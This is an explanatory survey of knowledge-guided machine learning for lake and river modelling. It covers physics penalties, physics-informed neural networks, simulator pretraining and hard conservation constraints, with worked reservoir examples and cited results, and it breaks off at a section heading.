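# Knowledge-guided machine learning: building scientific theory into models and measuring how much of it they use

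## Scientific theory, machine learning and what it means for a model to use a theory

Knowledge-guided machine learning (KGML) is a family of methods for building models from both scientific knowledge and data. The knowledge may be a conservation law, a differential equation, a symmetry or a whole simulator. The data are usually measurements, and they are usually scarce. Researchers in hydrology, lake science, climate and fluid dynamics use several names for these methods, including theory-guided data science, physics-guided machine learning and physics-informed machine learning. The field grew out of dissatisfaction with older models built from equations alone or from data alone. Modelling lakes and rivers illustrates the problems with both approaches.

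### Models built from equations

A process-based model computes its predictions from scientific equations and leaves a few numbers, its parameters, for people to fit to measurements. About the smallest useful example is a single reservoir that fills with rain and drains into a river. Hydrologists count the water as a depth, in millimetres spread over the land that feeds the river. Suppose the storage S is 100 mm in the morning, 10 mm of rain (P) falls during the day and 2 mm evaporates (E). The outflow Q follows the rule Q = S/k, where k is a drainage time of 20 days, so Q = 100/20 = 5 mm. The water balance then fixes the next day's storage:

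S(next) = S + P − E − Q = 100 + 10 − 2 − 5 = 103 mm

The next day, the outflow is 103/20 = 5.15 mm, and the calculation continues for as long as there is weather data.

The water balance expresses a conservation law, and it is exact as long as it includes every inflow and outflow. The rule Q = S/k, by contrast, is a convenient assumption about how ground drains. Real catchments follow it roughly, and k has to be fitted to data.

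The General Lake Model (GLM), a widely used simulator of lake temperature, applies the same principle to heat instead of water. Sunlight warms the surface and fades with depth, layers mix, and evaporation and outgoing radiation carry heat away. Its parameters describe properties such as water clarity and shelter from the wind. Modellers calibrate them for each lake by running the model with many combinations of values and keeping the one with the smallest error. Jia, Willard and colleagues (2020), in *Physics-Guided Machine Learning for Scientific Discovery*, measured the effect of calibration on Lake Mendota in Wisconsin. With default parameters, GLM's root mean squared error (RMSE, a typical error size that gives large misses extra weight) was 2.95 °C. Calibrating on all 8,037 training observations reduced it to 1.84 °C, but calibrating on 16 of them reduced it only to 2.62 °C. Most lakes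 are closer to the 16-observation case, since fewer than 5% of the lakes that the US Geological Survey studies have even ten days of temperature observations.

Calibration also cannot repair an equation that is wrong. Karpatne, Jia and Kumar (2024), in *Knowledge-guided Machine Learning*, a review of the field, note that modellers understand a lake's heat and water budgets fairly well, but its dissolved oxygen, organic matter and algae much less well. For those they rely on loosely grounded formulas, and the version of GLM that includes water chemistry has several hundred parameters. Calibration also takes a lot of computing, because each combination of values that a modeller tries requires a complete run of the simulator. Calibrating each lake more carefully therefore means modelling fewer lakes.

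Process-based river models show the same limits at a national scale. Hydrologists score predicted flow with the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), which is 1 minus the ratio of the prediction's total squared error to that of always guessing the mean flow. A perfect prediction scores 1, and always guessing the mean scores 0. In *Hourly U.S.-wide flood simulation*, Yang, Lonzarich and colleagues (2026) found that the National Water Model, the extensively calibrated process-based system that the United States runs operationally, had a median hourly NSE of 0.461 at 2,831 gauges.

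### Models built from data

A neural network is a flexible formula with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and it starts with no built-in assumptions about lakes or rivers. Training changes the weights step by step to lower the training loss, a single number, often the mean squared error, that measures how far the predictions are from the measurements. For daily weather and other sequences, the usual network is the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries hidden states from one time step to the next. Its gates control how much new information enters, how much old information stays and how much reaches the output. Hydrologists adopted LSTMs partly because this design resembles a reservoir with valves, but an ordinary LSTM does not require its states to represent stored water.

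A low training loss proves little, so modellers score a network on data held out from training. In *Physics-guided Neural Networks (PGNN)*, Karpatne, Watkins and colleagues (2017) held out a continuous block of time in the middle of each lake's record, because the temperature on a randomly chosen day is nearly the same as on the day before. An out-of-distribution test is harder still because it scores the model under conditions unlike those in the training data, such as a hotter climate or a bigger storm.

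Jia and colleagues trained an LSTM and calibrated GLM on the same Lake Mendota observations, and varied how many each model received. The errors are RMSE in °C on 5,121 held-out observations.

| Training observations | GLM, calibrated | LSTM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2% (16) | 2.62 | 4.62 |
| 2% | 2.42 | 2.31 |
| 20% | 2.32 | 1.53 |
| 100% (8,037) | 1.84 | 1.49 |

With 16 observations, the network is far worse than the simulator. At 2%, the difference between them is within the spread between repeated runs, and from 20% upwards the network is clearly better.

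An accurate model can also make physically inconsistent predictions. Water is densest near 4 °C, and denser water sinks, so density in a real lake should never decrease with depth. On Lake Mille Lacs in Minnesota, Karpatne and colleagues found that a plain neural network predicted temperature more accurately than calibrated GLM, with an RMSE of 1.18 °C against 1.69 °C. But in about 73% of time steps, the network's predicted temperatures put denser water above lighter water somewhere in the lake, which GLM's almost never did. A biologist who wanted to know when the lake mixes would be better off with GLM, despite its larger temperature error.

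Extrapolation is the remaining weakness, and it shows clearly in models of river flow. Baste, Klotz and colleagues (*Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, 2025) trained LSTMs on 196 Swiss catchments. On ordinary held-out years the networks had a median NSE of 0.84, against 0.50 for an established process-based model. The team then replaced observed heavy rain with design storms, the statistically estimated 50-year, 100-year and 300-year rainfalls that engineers build for. The trained weights capped the flow the LSTMs could predict at 73 mm a day, although the training data included a flood of 183 mm. Their actual predictions never exceeded 60 mm, even with 1,000 mm of rain a day for several days. In the three catchments with the strongest response, the 300-year storm brought 39% more rain than the 50-year storm, but the LSTM's predicted flow rose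 by only 6%. Larger networks and added American data raised the cap but left it below the largest floods in training. Baste and colleagues think better training could fix much of this, though the other loss functions they tried helped only partly.

Predicting streamflow in a warmer climate is a different kind of extrapolation. *Assessing the Physical Realism of Deep Learning Hydrologic Model Projections* (2022) compares an LSTM with three process-based models on 15 Californian watersheds under imposed warming. In all three process-based models, a smaller share of the rain reached the river because evaporation increased, but in some watersheds the LSTM predicted a larger share. The process-based projections are not observations either, but a physical mechanism explains their decrease, while the LSTM's increase has no mechanism that a hydrologist would recognise.

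Networks trained on data alone can still be a good choice in some settings. On a well-studied set of smaller American basins, Yang and colleagues found that a recent LSTM and their own model, which couples a neural network to hydrological equations, had about equal median hourly NSE, at 0.726 and 0.710. For floods of the 100-year class and above, the coupled model's peak errors were 34% smaller. The two models used different rainfall records, which may explain some of that gap. Still, the pattern fits the Swiss result that theory matters most where data are scarce.

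### How the programme arose

Karpatne, Atluri and colleagues (2016), in *Theory-guided Data Science*, a preprint of December 2016, gave the programme its first full statement. Their cautionary tale was Google Flu Trends, a system that estimated flu-related doctor visits from search queries. It worked at first and later overestimated the visits by more than a factor of two. They argued that scientific problems invite this kind of failure, since they combine many variables with few representative samples, and they proposed to judge models by a revised standard:

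Performance ∝ Accuracy + Simplicity + Consistency

Consistency here means agreement with known science. The statistical argument for it is that many candidate models fit a small sample about equally well, so discarding those that contradict known science lowers the risk of choosing a wrong one. This holds only if the science is right. Rejecting models that violate the water balance is safe if the balance is complete, but rejecting those that violate Q = S/k may eliminate the true model.

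Two kinds of network followed within a year. The physics-guided network for lake temperature, in October 2017, combined measurements with partial knowledge, namely GLM's simulations and the density rule. A month later, Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis (2017) introduced physics-informed neural networks in *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part I)*. They trained these networks to satisfy a partial differential equation, either to solve it or to discover it from data. By 2021 the US National Science Foundation was funding *Harnessing the Data Revolution*, a two-year, $1.8 million project led by the University of Minnesota that tried the approach on lakes, climate, hydrology and translational biology. A book, *Knowledge Guided Machine Learning*, came out in 2022, and the 2024 review surveyed an already large literature.

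*Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning*, a short summary of that review by Karpatne, Jia and Kumar for the AAAI-26 conference, still listed standard benchmark datasets and evaluation protocols among the things the field lacks. In hydrology, Li, Li and colleagues knew of no shared benchmark that tested whether hydrological models obey conservation laws on newly generated cases, and they published one in *HydroTuring* in November 2026.

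### The choices a builder faces

Before training, a builder has to decide what form the knowledge will take. For the reservoir, it could be the balance equation, the drainage rule, or a thousand years of storage and outflow simulated with both. Someone who trusts neither k nor the straight-line rule might know only that more storage never gives less outflow, which is a weaker statement but less likely to be wrong. Other fields use symmetries, or knowledge graphs, which record relationships between entities.

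The purpose of the network depends on how complete and correct the knowledge is. If the equations describe the system fully, as with an idealised partial differential equation, the network serves only to solve them faster. The equations for a lake or a catchment omit some processes and approximate others, so the network also has to improve on them, and the builder needs a way to let data override the theory where the theory is poor.

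Karpatne and colleagues treat control as a continuum between the process-based model and the neural network. At the process-centric end, a network might use soil and slope to supply a value of k, and the reservoir equations would compute the outflow. At the other end, the network computes the outflow and the equations only guide its training. A hybrid model is any model in which a neural network and a process-based model both help compute the prediction.

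Finally, builders decide where the knowledge enters. They can add a term to the training loss that penalises violations, which is a soft constraint because violations remain possible, or choose a model structure that makes certain violations impossible, which is a hard constraint. They can also train a network on simulated data before it meets real measurements, or correct and fine-tune it afterwards. They often combine several of these methods.

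The decisions interact. If the real reservoir leaks through its bed but the builder has imposed a water balance without a leak as a hard constraint, the model will assign the leaked water to evaporation, outflow or an ever-growing storage. Something similar may have happened in four Swiss catchments where the mass-conserving hybrid did markedly worse than the LSTM. Baste and colleagues found that the hybrid timed the flows well, but its error in volume grew as the test went on. They suspected errors in the water budget that the hybrid's structure could not correct.

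### Four claims in one phrase

Authors often write that a trained model "uses" or "respects" a theory, which can mean at least four things. The first is that the model predicts better with the encoded theory than without it. The second is that the model's outputs obey the theory, whether or not anybody built it in. The third, which applies to hybrids, is that the learned part does not override the scientific part by cancelling or reshaping it. The fourth is that the network's hidden states contain the theory's quantities, such as storage, and that its predictions depend on them. Any of these claims can be true while another is false.

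A network trained on forty years of daily records from the reservoir could fit the outflow almost perfectly without help from theory. A water-balance constraint would then make its outputs follow the water balance more closely without making them more accurate. Jia and colleagues found a similar result at Lake Mendota when they added a penalty for breaking the lake's energy budget to an LSTM. With all the training data, the LSTM's error went from 1.49 to 1.47 °C, a change much smaller than the variation between runs, while the mismatch between the lake's predicted heat content and the heat flowing in and out shrank considerably.

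Theory can also make a model more accurate without making its predictions obey the theory. In one version of the 2017 lake network, Karpatne and colleagues added GLM's simulated temperatures as an input but imposed no density rule. The error fell on both lakes, from 2.07 to 1.93 °C on Mendota. On Mille Lacs, however, the share of time steps in which the network predicted denser water above lighter water barely changed, from about 73% to about 72%.

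A model made entirely of equations can also fail on compliance. A version of the reservoir could report 0.5 mm of evaporation but lose another 1.5 mm without reporting it. Storage would still end the day at 100 + 10 − 0.5 − 1.5 − 5 = 103 mm and the outflow would still be 5 mm, so a score that compares outflows would not detect the error. But the reported figures imply that storage rose by 4.5 mm, when it rose by only 3 mm. Li and colleagues tested this kind of failure by fitting two simple bucket models to the same runoff record, one of which sent 15% of its water input to a sink that its outputs never reported. The model with the unreported sink scored an NSE of 0.93 and the other scored 0.97. A widely cited guideline rates anything above 0.75 as very good.

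Overriding is harder to spot because a hybrid can be accurate and compliant while it happens. Suppose storage is 100 mm and the builder has fixed k at 10 days by mistake, but lets a network add a correction to the outflow. The equation gives 10 mm, the network adds −5 mm, and the total of 5 mm is right. If the model subtracts that total from storage, the balance closes as well. Or suppose the network picks a new k every day. With the same storage, a k of 12.5 days gives 8 mm of outflow and a k of 50 days gives 2 mm. If k is free enough, Q = S/k can produce any positive outflow, so keeping the equation in the code rules out almost nothing.

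Finding storage in a network's hidden states does not show that the network computes with it. A network that receives yesterday's outflow and weather can compute today's outflow as 0.95 × 5 + (10 − 2)/20 = 5.15 mm, which is exactly 103/20. This calculation uses the reservoir's equations with storage eliminated, so no step calculates storage. But storage in this system is always 20 times the outflow, so anyone who searches the hidden states for it will find a number that tracks it perfectly. To learn whether the network computes with storage, one would have to change that number and check whether the predictions change as the equations require. The hidden states might also track storage exactly, at 103 mm, while an output ceiling of the kind Baste and colleagues found holds the predicted outflow at 4 mm.

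## Encoding the theory as a penalty or as simulated training data

A penalty in the training loss and pretraining on simulated data both add theory to a neural network without changing its structure. In their 2024 review, Karpatne and colleagues call penalties the predominant way of combining scientific knowledge with machine learning, and pretraining on simulations one of the easiest. Neither method guarantees that the trained model will satisfy the theory.

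### What a penalty adds to the training loss

Training with a penalty minimises a sum:

total loss = data error + λ × violation of the theory

The data error is the ordinary training loss. The violation is zero when the predictions obey the theory and grows as they depart from it. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much the violation counts relative to the data error. Builders often add a term that keeps the network's weights small to discourage needlessly complicated fits.

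Suppose a network predicts both the reservoir's outflow and its storage on the next day. The reservoir again starts with 100 mm in store, gains 10 mm of rain and loses 2 mm to evaporation. The network predicts an outflow of 5 mm and unchanged storage. That means 10 mm came in and 7 mm went out, but storage did not rise, so 3 mm of water is unaccounted for. The squared violation is 9, and the penalty adds 9λ to the loss. If the measured outflow was also 5 mm, the data error is zero, and the penalty is the only sign of a problem.

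The penalty does not show which prediction is wrong, because raising either the predicted storage or the predicted outflow by 3 mm closes the balance. Here, raising the storage is the better correction, because moving the outflow away from 5 mm would increase the data error. On a day without a measurement, the choice depends only on what the network has learned from other days. The penalty's main advantage where measurements are scarce is that it needs no measured outflow or storage, so the builder can apply it on every day with weather data.

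The weight matters most when the theory is incomplete. Suppose 1 mm a day leaks through the bed, and the builder measures both the outflow (5 mm) and the next day's storage (102 mm) but leaves the leak out of the balance. Predictions that match both measurements then violate the balance by 1 mm. With λ = 1 and squared errors, the total loss is lowest at an outflow of 5.33 mm and a storage of 102.33 mm, so the penalty makes both predictions worse. With λ = 0.01 each error is only about 0.01 mm, and with a very large λ each approaches 0.5 mm.

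### Two penalties for lake temperature

The lake network that Karpatne and colleagues published in 2017 shows how to build a penalty from a rule about direction. Density should never fall with depth. The network predicts temperature, so the team first converted each predicted temperature Y, in °C, into a density in kg/m³ with a standard formula:

ρ = 1000 × (1 − (Y + 288.9414)(Y − 3.9863)² / (508929.2 (Y + 68.12963)))

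If the network predicts 10 °C at a depth of 5 m and 12 °C at 5.5 m, the formula gives densities of 999.73 and 999.53 kg/m³. The lower layer is less dense by 0.20 kg/m³, which is the violation. If the lower layer is denser, the violation is zero, however large the difference. The penalty averages the violations over all neighbouring depths and all dates.

The team trained on 3,000 temperature measurements per lake but computed the penalty on a grid with a point every half metre on each of 13,058 days. This gave about 300,000 usable points for Lake Mille Lacs and 660,000 for Lake Mendota. Because density and squared temperature have different units and spreads, the team set λ to the ratio of their standard deviations instead of tuning it.

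On Mille Lacs, with GLM's simulations as an extra input and the penalty in the loss, the network's error was 0.73 °C, and the share of days with a density violation fell from about 72% to nearly zero. On Mendota, the penalty lowered the error from 1.93 to 1.79 °C. The team measured temperature errors against held-out measurements but counted violations on the same grid used to compute the penalty during training. The near-zero rate therefore shows that training nearly eliminated violations on the days it penalized, but is weaker evidence about days outside the grid.

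A rule about direction is hard to get wrong, but it also rules out little. A lake at the same temperature from top to bottom all year would satisfy it. Jia and colleagues imposed a stricter constraint on their LSTM, an energy budget. The heat content of the lake is the sum over depths of temperature × density × layer volume × the specific heat of water. Each day, the change in heat content (ΔU) should equal the heat coming in (F_in) minus the heat going out (F_out). They calculated these flows from the weather data and the predicted temperatures, so this penalty needs no measured temperatures either.

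Their budget leaves out minor processes, and the weather records contain errors, so an exact balance would be wrong. They therefore penalised only the part of the mismatch above a tolerance τ:

violation = average over ice-free days of max(0, |ΔU − (F_in − F_out)| − τ)

They set τ to 24 watts per square metre, the largest daily mismatch that GLM itself produced, and λ to 0.01. A mismatch of 24 W/m² would change the temperature of a 10-metre column of water by only about 0.05 °C in a day, but the same error in the same direction every day would add up to 1.5 °C in a month without any penalty. They also found that a larger λ reduced the mismatch further but could make predictions on new data worse, for the same reason that the leak spoiled the reservoir's predictions.

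### Physics-informed neural networks

In both lake models, measurements do most of the work. A physics-informed neural network of the kind that Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis introduced can do without measurements, because the penalty contains a complete differential equation. The usual test case is the convection equation, which describes a profile u that moves along a line at a constant speed β:

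∂u/∂t + β ∂u/∂x = 0

In this equation, the rate of change in time and β times the slope in space sum to zero at every point. If the profile starts as a sine wave on a loop of length 2π, the exact solution is u = sin(x − βt), the same wave shifted by βt.

The network takes a position x and a time t as inputs and returns an estimate û of the solution. Software can differentiate a neural network exactly, so the builder can calculate both terms of the equation at any point. Their sum is the residual, which would be zero for a true solution. The training loss is then

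loss = average of (û(x, 0) − sin x)² + λ × average of (∂û/∂t + β ∂û/∂x)² + average of (û(0, t) − û(2π, t))²

The first term penalizes differences between the network's output and the starting profile. The middle term is the squared residual at sampled points in space and time, called collocation points. The last term penalizes any mismatch between the two ends of the loop. For the reservoir in continuous time, the residual would be dS/dt − P + E + S/k.

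### Why a small residual can accompany a wrong solution

A residual close to zero does not show that such a network has solved the equation, partly because the loss includes the equation only at the sampled points. A function that is zero everywhere satisfies the convection equation and misses only the starting profile. With sampled times 0.01 apart, a flexible enough function could begin as the correct sine wave, drop to zero before the next sampled time and still have no residual at any sampled point. More generally, *Neither Precision Nor Architecture Alone* (He and Yuan, 2026) builds on a theorem that for any finite set of sampled points, infinitely many functions have zero residual there and a nonzero residual almost everywhere else.

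In practice, failures are mostly failures of optimisation. In *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021) trained a small network on the convection equation at increasing speeds β, with at least ten random starts for each speed. The network worked at low speeds, but its relative error was 75% at β = 20, 90% at β = 30 and 96% at β = 40. The networks fitted the wave up to a certain time but not after it.

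They then kept the architecture the same and changed the training, which showed that the network was large enough to represent the answer and that training had caused the failures. They trained it first on a low speed, used the resulting weights as the starting point for a slightly higher speed, and repeated this until they reached the target. This reduced the errors at the same three speeds to 1%, 2% and 5%. Solving the problem one short time interval after another also helped, cutting the error from 93% to 2% in one hard case of an equation that combines a chemical reaction with diffusion.

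Training is hard partly because the terms of the loss compete. A change to the weights that improves the starting profile can increase the residual. *Mitigating Gradient Pathology in PINNs through Aligned Constraint* (2026) gives a geometric reason. Networks with a low residual form a kind of valley floor in the space of possible weights. Near the floor, the residual pushes the weights straight towards it, while the boundary term generally pushes them partly up the valley wall.

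Krishnapriyan and colleagues found that tuning λ changed the error but could not eliminate the failure. A small λ made the loss easier to minimise but gave solutions that did not satisfy the equation, while a large λ made the loss surface more irregular. The derivatives in the residual also make the loss far steeper in some directions than in others, and ordinary gradient descent makes little progress along the shallow ones.

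### What later work has repaired

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argued in *FP64 is All You Need* that the optimiser was stopping too early, whereas Krishnapriyan and colleagues thought it was getting stuck in a poor local minimum. Most researchers train these networks with L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates the curvature of the loss from its recent steps. The standard software ends a round of L-BFGS when progress falls below 10⁻⁷. In single precision, the usual number format for neural networks, the smallest change the computer can register in a number near 1 is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. Rounding therefore hides slow progress, and the optimiser stops as if it had converged.

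Their most direct evidence came from a network that had already failed on the convection equation. They switched it to double precision, which carries about sixteen significant digits instead of seven, and trained it for another 2,000 steps. The loss fell slightly, without first rising over a barrier, and the error dropped steeply. Networks trained in double precision from the start also did well. At β = 50 the error fell from 69% to 0.6%, and on three other standard problems it fell from 27–98% to 0.8–2.7%.

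The same results show that a small loss means little on its own. The single-precision network with the 69% error had a loss of 0.013, and no one could tell from that value alone that the loss could fall by a factor of more than 2,000, to the 0.000005 of the double-precision network.

In 2026, He and Yuan tested this remedy alongside an earlier one from the same group. The earlier remedy replaces the plain network with PINNMamba, a sequence-processing network that predicts overlapping stretches of time, and adds an alignment penalty that makes those stretches agree where they overlap. He and Yuan fixed most of their rules in advance, counted a relative error below 5% as success, and reported each random start separately. The table shows how many of five starts succeeded on the convection equation at β = 50.

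| Network | Single precision | Double precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain network | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| PINNMamba without alignment | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| PINNMamba with alignment | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The success counts understate how much double precision helped the plain network. Its errors ranged from 80% to 101% in single precision. In double precision, four of the five errors were between 4.5% and 8%, and the fifth was 74%. Xu and colleagues were right that precision matters a great deal, but their claim that double precision removes the failures altogether did not hold under a different training set-up. Results also depended heavily on the random start. With alignment, switching to double precision cut the error from 55% to 0.5% for one start and raised it from just under 5% to 129% for another.

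Other recent work tries to reduce the computation these remedies need or to explain them. *Curvature-aware dynamic precision approach for physics-informed neural networks* (2026) switches to the slower double precision only when the loss is sharply curved during training. *Global Convergence of Second-Order Methods for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) analyses when optimisers that use curvature converge, for a linear equation and networks with a very large number of weights. *Expressive Shallow Networks for Physics-Informed Learning* (2026) argues that such optimisers and double precision are still not enough. Physics-informed networks can now solve the 2021 test problems, but users probably need to train from several random starts and compare the results with an independent reference solution to know which runs worked.

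### Pretraining on a simulator

A process-based model contains much more knowledge than a penalty can easily express, and its simulations reflect all of its equations at once. In pretraining, the builder runs the model on weather data and trains a network to reproduce the simulated output. The builder then fine-tunes the network by continuing its training on real measurements. The model can produce a value for every depth and day, so there is always enough data for pretraining.

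Jia and colleagues pretrained their LSTM, with the energy penalty in its loss, on simulations of Lake Mendota from GLM with default parameters. Before any fine-tuning, the network was already more accurate than GLM, with an error of 2.46 °C against 2.95 °C. The team traced the improvement to deep water. GLM divides the lake into layers that split and merge, which produces temperature jumps that the real lake does not have, and the network learned a smoother version. At a depth of 9 m, though, a network trained on simulations of that depth kept most of GLM's bias, with an error of 4.75 °C against 5.33 °C.

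To see how much a bad simulator matters, the team also simulated lakes that differed from Mendota on purpose. One was shaped like a barrel, another like a martini glass, and a third had Florida's weather. They pretrained a network on each and fine-tuned it on Mendota's measurements. The errors below are in °C on held-out measurements, and every network includes the energy penalty.

| Measurements for fine-tuning | No pretraining | Default GLM | Barrel | Martini glass | Florida weather |
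| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 2.46 | 3.24 | 5.34 | 9.11 |
| 0.2% (16) | 4.11 | 2.06 | 2.06 | 3.03 | 2.60 |
| 2% | 2.15 | 1.59 | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.76 |
| 20% | 1.49 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.49 | 1.47 |
| 100% (8,037) | 1.47 | 1.38 | 1.38 | 1.46 | 1.39 |

With only 16 measurements, every kind of pretraining was better than none, even pretraining on simulations that used Florida weather. The simulations misrepresented the lake but still captured how water warms and cools over the seasons. The exception was the network pretrained on a simulated lake shaped like a martini glass, which was no better than a network without pretraining when both had 2% of the measurements, or about 160. With that many measurements, a network could learn about as much from the data alone as it could from simulations of the wrong lake.

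The kind of error in the simulator matters as well as its size. Suppose someone simulates the reservoir with k = 10 days when the true value is 20. The simulated store drains twice as fast as the real one, but over a long record the total outflow still equals rain minus evaporation. A network pretrained on these data learns the right volumes but the wrong timing, so fine-tuning has to correct only the timing. If the simulation leaves out a leak, the volumes are wrong too. Fine-tuning can correct only the errors that the measurements reveal, so measurements taken only at a lake's surface do little to correct the simulator's mistakes about deep water.

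In their review, Karpatne and colleagues describe ways to reduce the bias that carries over from simulations. One is to pretrain on many sets of simulations with different parameter values, so that the network does not learn a single wrong set and adapts faster to a new site. Another is to account for processes that the simulations leave out. Most stream models ignore dams, for example, so researchers have combined separate simulations of streams and reservoirs in a network that represents how streams and reservoirs connect, and pretrained on the combination.

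### Applying the theory after the main training

In physics-guided fine-tuning, builders take a network already trained on data, add a penalty for violating the theory to the loss, and continue training. The penalty needs no new measurements, so they can apply it to conditions nobody has measured, such as a warmer climate. The network may become less accurate on the original data as it learns to satisfy the theory, so the loss usually also includes either the data error or a term that keeps the new predictions close to the old ones.

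Guidance at inference corrects each prediction towards the theory as the model produces it, without changing its weights. It suits generative models such as diffusion models, which build an output by removing noise in many small steps, because each step can include a small correction. A builder can change the theory without retraining the model, but every prediction takes more computing.

The reservoir example shows the weakness of this method. The network predicted an outflow of 5 mm and a storage of 100 mm, which left 3 mm unaccounted for. The smallest correction that closes the balance adds 1.5 mm to each, giving an outflow of 6.5 mm and a storage of 101.5 mm. The prediction now satisfies the water balance exactly, but the outflow, which was right before, is wrong. During training, the error against measured outflows would have penalized that change. At inference there are no measurements,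 so the builder has to decide which outputs the correction may change. Letting it change only storage gives the right value of 103 mm.

### When the knowledge is wrong or does not fit the task

All these methods assume that the theory is worth imposing. Bielski's (2025) doctoral thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, *Addressing Low-Quality Domain Knowledge in Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning*, tested what happens when the theory is partly wrong. In one experiment, a model predicted the electrical power of a small gas turbine from its control signal. Engineers know that the turbine's power is either steady or changing at about 6.4 watts per second, up or down. Bielski's penalty measured how far each predicted change was from the nearest of these three rates.

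With the correct rates, the penalty cut the prediction error by 30 to 40%, and a network trained on two recordings with the penalty did better than one trained on six without it. When Bielski gave the penalty false rates, it still helped if the assumed rate of change was up to eight times too high or too low, but it did harm beyond that. The steady state stayed correct in every version of the rule, which may account for much of this tolerance. The penalty also helped when the knowledge was vaguer, with each permitted rate widened into a range reaching a quarter of the way to the next one, but it made predictions worse at half the distance, where the ranges met.

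Too large a weight did more damage. At ten times the best λ, even the best of five networks had errors of 453 and 410 watts on the two test recordings, compared with 193 and 272 for the best network without a penalty. The overweighted network reproduced the permitted rates of change but not the actual power level. Bielski also used these two test recordings to choose λ, so the gain of 30 to 40% is probably somewhat overstated.

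Correct knowledge can also cause harm if experts organised it for another purpose. Bielski examined this in ontology-guided learning. An ontology is a structured description of how concepts relate, such as the tree that places a species in a genus and a genus in a family, or ICD-9, a similar tree that doctors use to classify diagnoses. A network can use such a tree to share what it learns between related classes, which should help most with rare ones.

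Bielski's measure compares two networks with the same architecture and data, one with the ontology and one without. It scores each class or medical code by the change in performance that the ontology brings for that class or for patients whose records contain that code. The mismatch is the percentage of classes or codes with a negative score. The table gives overall accuracy and mismatch for three image collections and for three predictions from hospital records, the latter with the larger of two network sizes.

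| Task | Accuracy without ontology (%) | Accuracy with ontology (%) | Mismatch (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Butterfly species | 84.8 | 85.8 | 25.5 |
| Bird species | 85.2 | 88.1 | 16.5 |
| Vegetables and fruit | 86.3 | 88.8 | 40.2 |
| Heart disease at next visit | 79.7 | 81.3 | 20.1 |
| Diabetes at next visit | 85.7 | 90.3 | 11.5 |
| All diagnoses at next visit | 66.2 | 71.3 | 29.7 |

In every task, the ontology raised overall accuracy but came with worse results for a sizeable minority of classes or codes. A doctor who cares about one of the affected diagnoses would not see this in an average. On diabetes, a much smaller network gained far more from the ontology, rising from 70.3% to 89.0% with a mismatch of only 4.7%. Knowledge seems to help most when the network has little capacity to find the same patterns itself.

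The mismatch percentages probably overestimate harm. Two networks trained separately without any ontology would also differ from class to class, so some negative scores would appear by chance. Comparing two such networks would show how many. The hospital figures also include patients from the training data.

Bielski looked at the ten medical categories with the lowest scores in the task of predicting all diagnoses and found plausible causes in the ICD-9 tree. Some closely related categories sit on separate branches with no meaningful common ancestor, so the network treats them as unrelated. This is not an error in ICD-9, which was not built for predicting a patient's next diagnosis. Bielski sketched rearranged branches for drug dependence and digestive disorders that would suit the task better.

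## Building the theory into the structure of the network

A hard constraint builds the theory into the network's calculation so that its predictions satisfy the theory whatever the weights are. Penalties and pretraining don't guarantee this. The simplest hard constraints fix the sign of a prediction. River flow cannot be negative, for example, so a builder can use e^z as the predicted outflow, where z is the network's last number before this step. The model then never predicts a negative flow, however badly it is trained, but it can still predict an implausible 5,000 mm a day.

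### Computing one output as the remainder of a balance

On the reservoir's first day, 10 mm of rain fell. Suppose a network predicts evaporation (E) of 2 mm and a rise in storage (ΔS) of 3 mm. The builder does not let it predict the outflow. A fixed last step computes the outflow from the water balance:

Q = P − E − ΔS = 10 − 2 − 3 = 5 mm

The balance closes no matter what the network predicts for the other two quantities. *Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems* (Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues, 2019) generalizes this method. If a model has p outputs and must satisfy n independent conservation laws, the network predicts p − n outputs, and fixed layers solve the laws for the other n. Those layers are in place during training, so an error in the outflow changes the weights that produced the evaporation and the storage. If the builder computes the remainder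 only after training, the network has not been trained to make it accurate.

One study built four laws, covering energy, water and two kinds of radiation, into a network that imitates how clouds and convection move heat and water through a column of air in a climate simulation. The network predicted 214 of the 218 outputs, and fixed layers computed the other four from the laws. Its mean squared error was within 3% of the best unconstrained network's, and its energy, water and radiation budgets balanced to about a billionth of a percent. In networks that were instead penalized for violating the laws, increasing the weight of the penalty steadily reduced the violations but increased the error.

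A closed balance restricts how errors combine, but not how large they are. If the network predicts 4 mm of evaporation instead of 2 and gets storage right, the outflow comes out as 3 mm instead of 5, and the two errors cancel. Writing e for the error in each quantity, the squared violation is

(e_E + e_ΔS + e_Q)² = e_E² + e_ΔS² + e_Q² + 2(e_E e_ΔS + e_E e_Q + e_ΔS e_Q)

A hard constraint sets the left side to zero, but the squared errors can still be large if the products are negative enough to offset them. Consistent with this, Beucler and colleagues found that the constraint improved the total heating and moistening term in the energy budget but not its separate parts. Closed budgets also did not guarantee good predictions far outside the training data, such as for the tropics of a warmer climate.

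The remainder also collects the errors in all the other terms of the balance. If the errors in evaporation and storage were independent and equally large, the error in the outflow would be about 1.4 times as large as either. Beucler and colleagues placed the remainder at different heights in the air column, and each network did worst at the height chosen for its remainder. Giving the remainder more weight in the training loss removed this effect. The remainder can also be negative. With 4 mm of evaporation and a 9 mm rise in storage, the formula gives an outflow of −3 mm.

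In newer methods, the network predicts every output, so none has to be chosen as the remainder. A final layer then moves the whole set to the nearest point that satisfies the laws. Guidance at inference makes the same kind of correction, but this layer also operates during training, so the network can learn to compensate for the correction's side effects. A formula gives the nearest point for a linear balance, but the layer has to search for it when the laws are nonlinear. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* (2025) runs an iterative search inside the network, and *HardNet++* (2026) also targets nonlinear laws for which no formula exists. Both handle inequalities as well as equations, so a builder can require both a closed balance and a positive outflow.

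### Recurrent cells that only move water between stores

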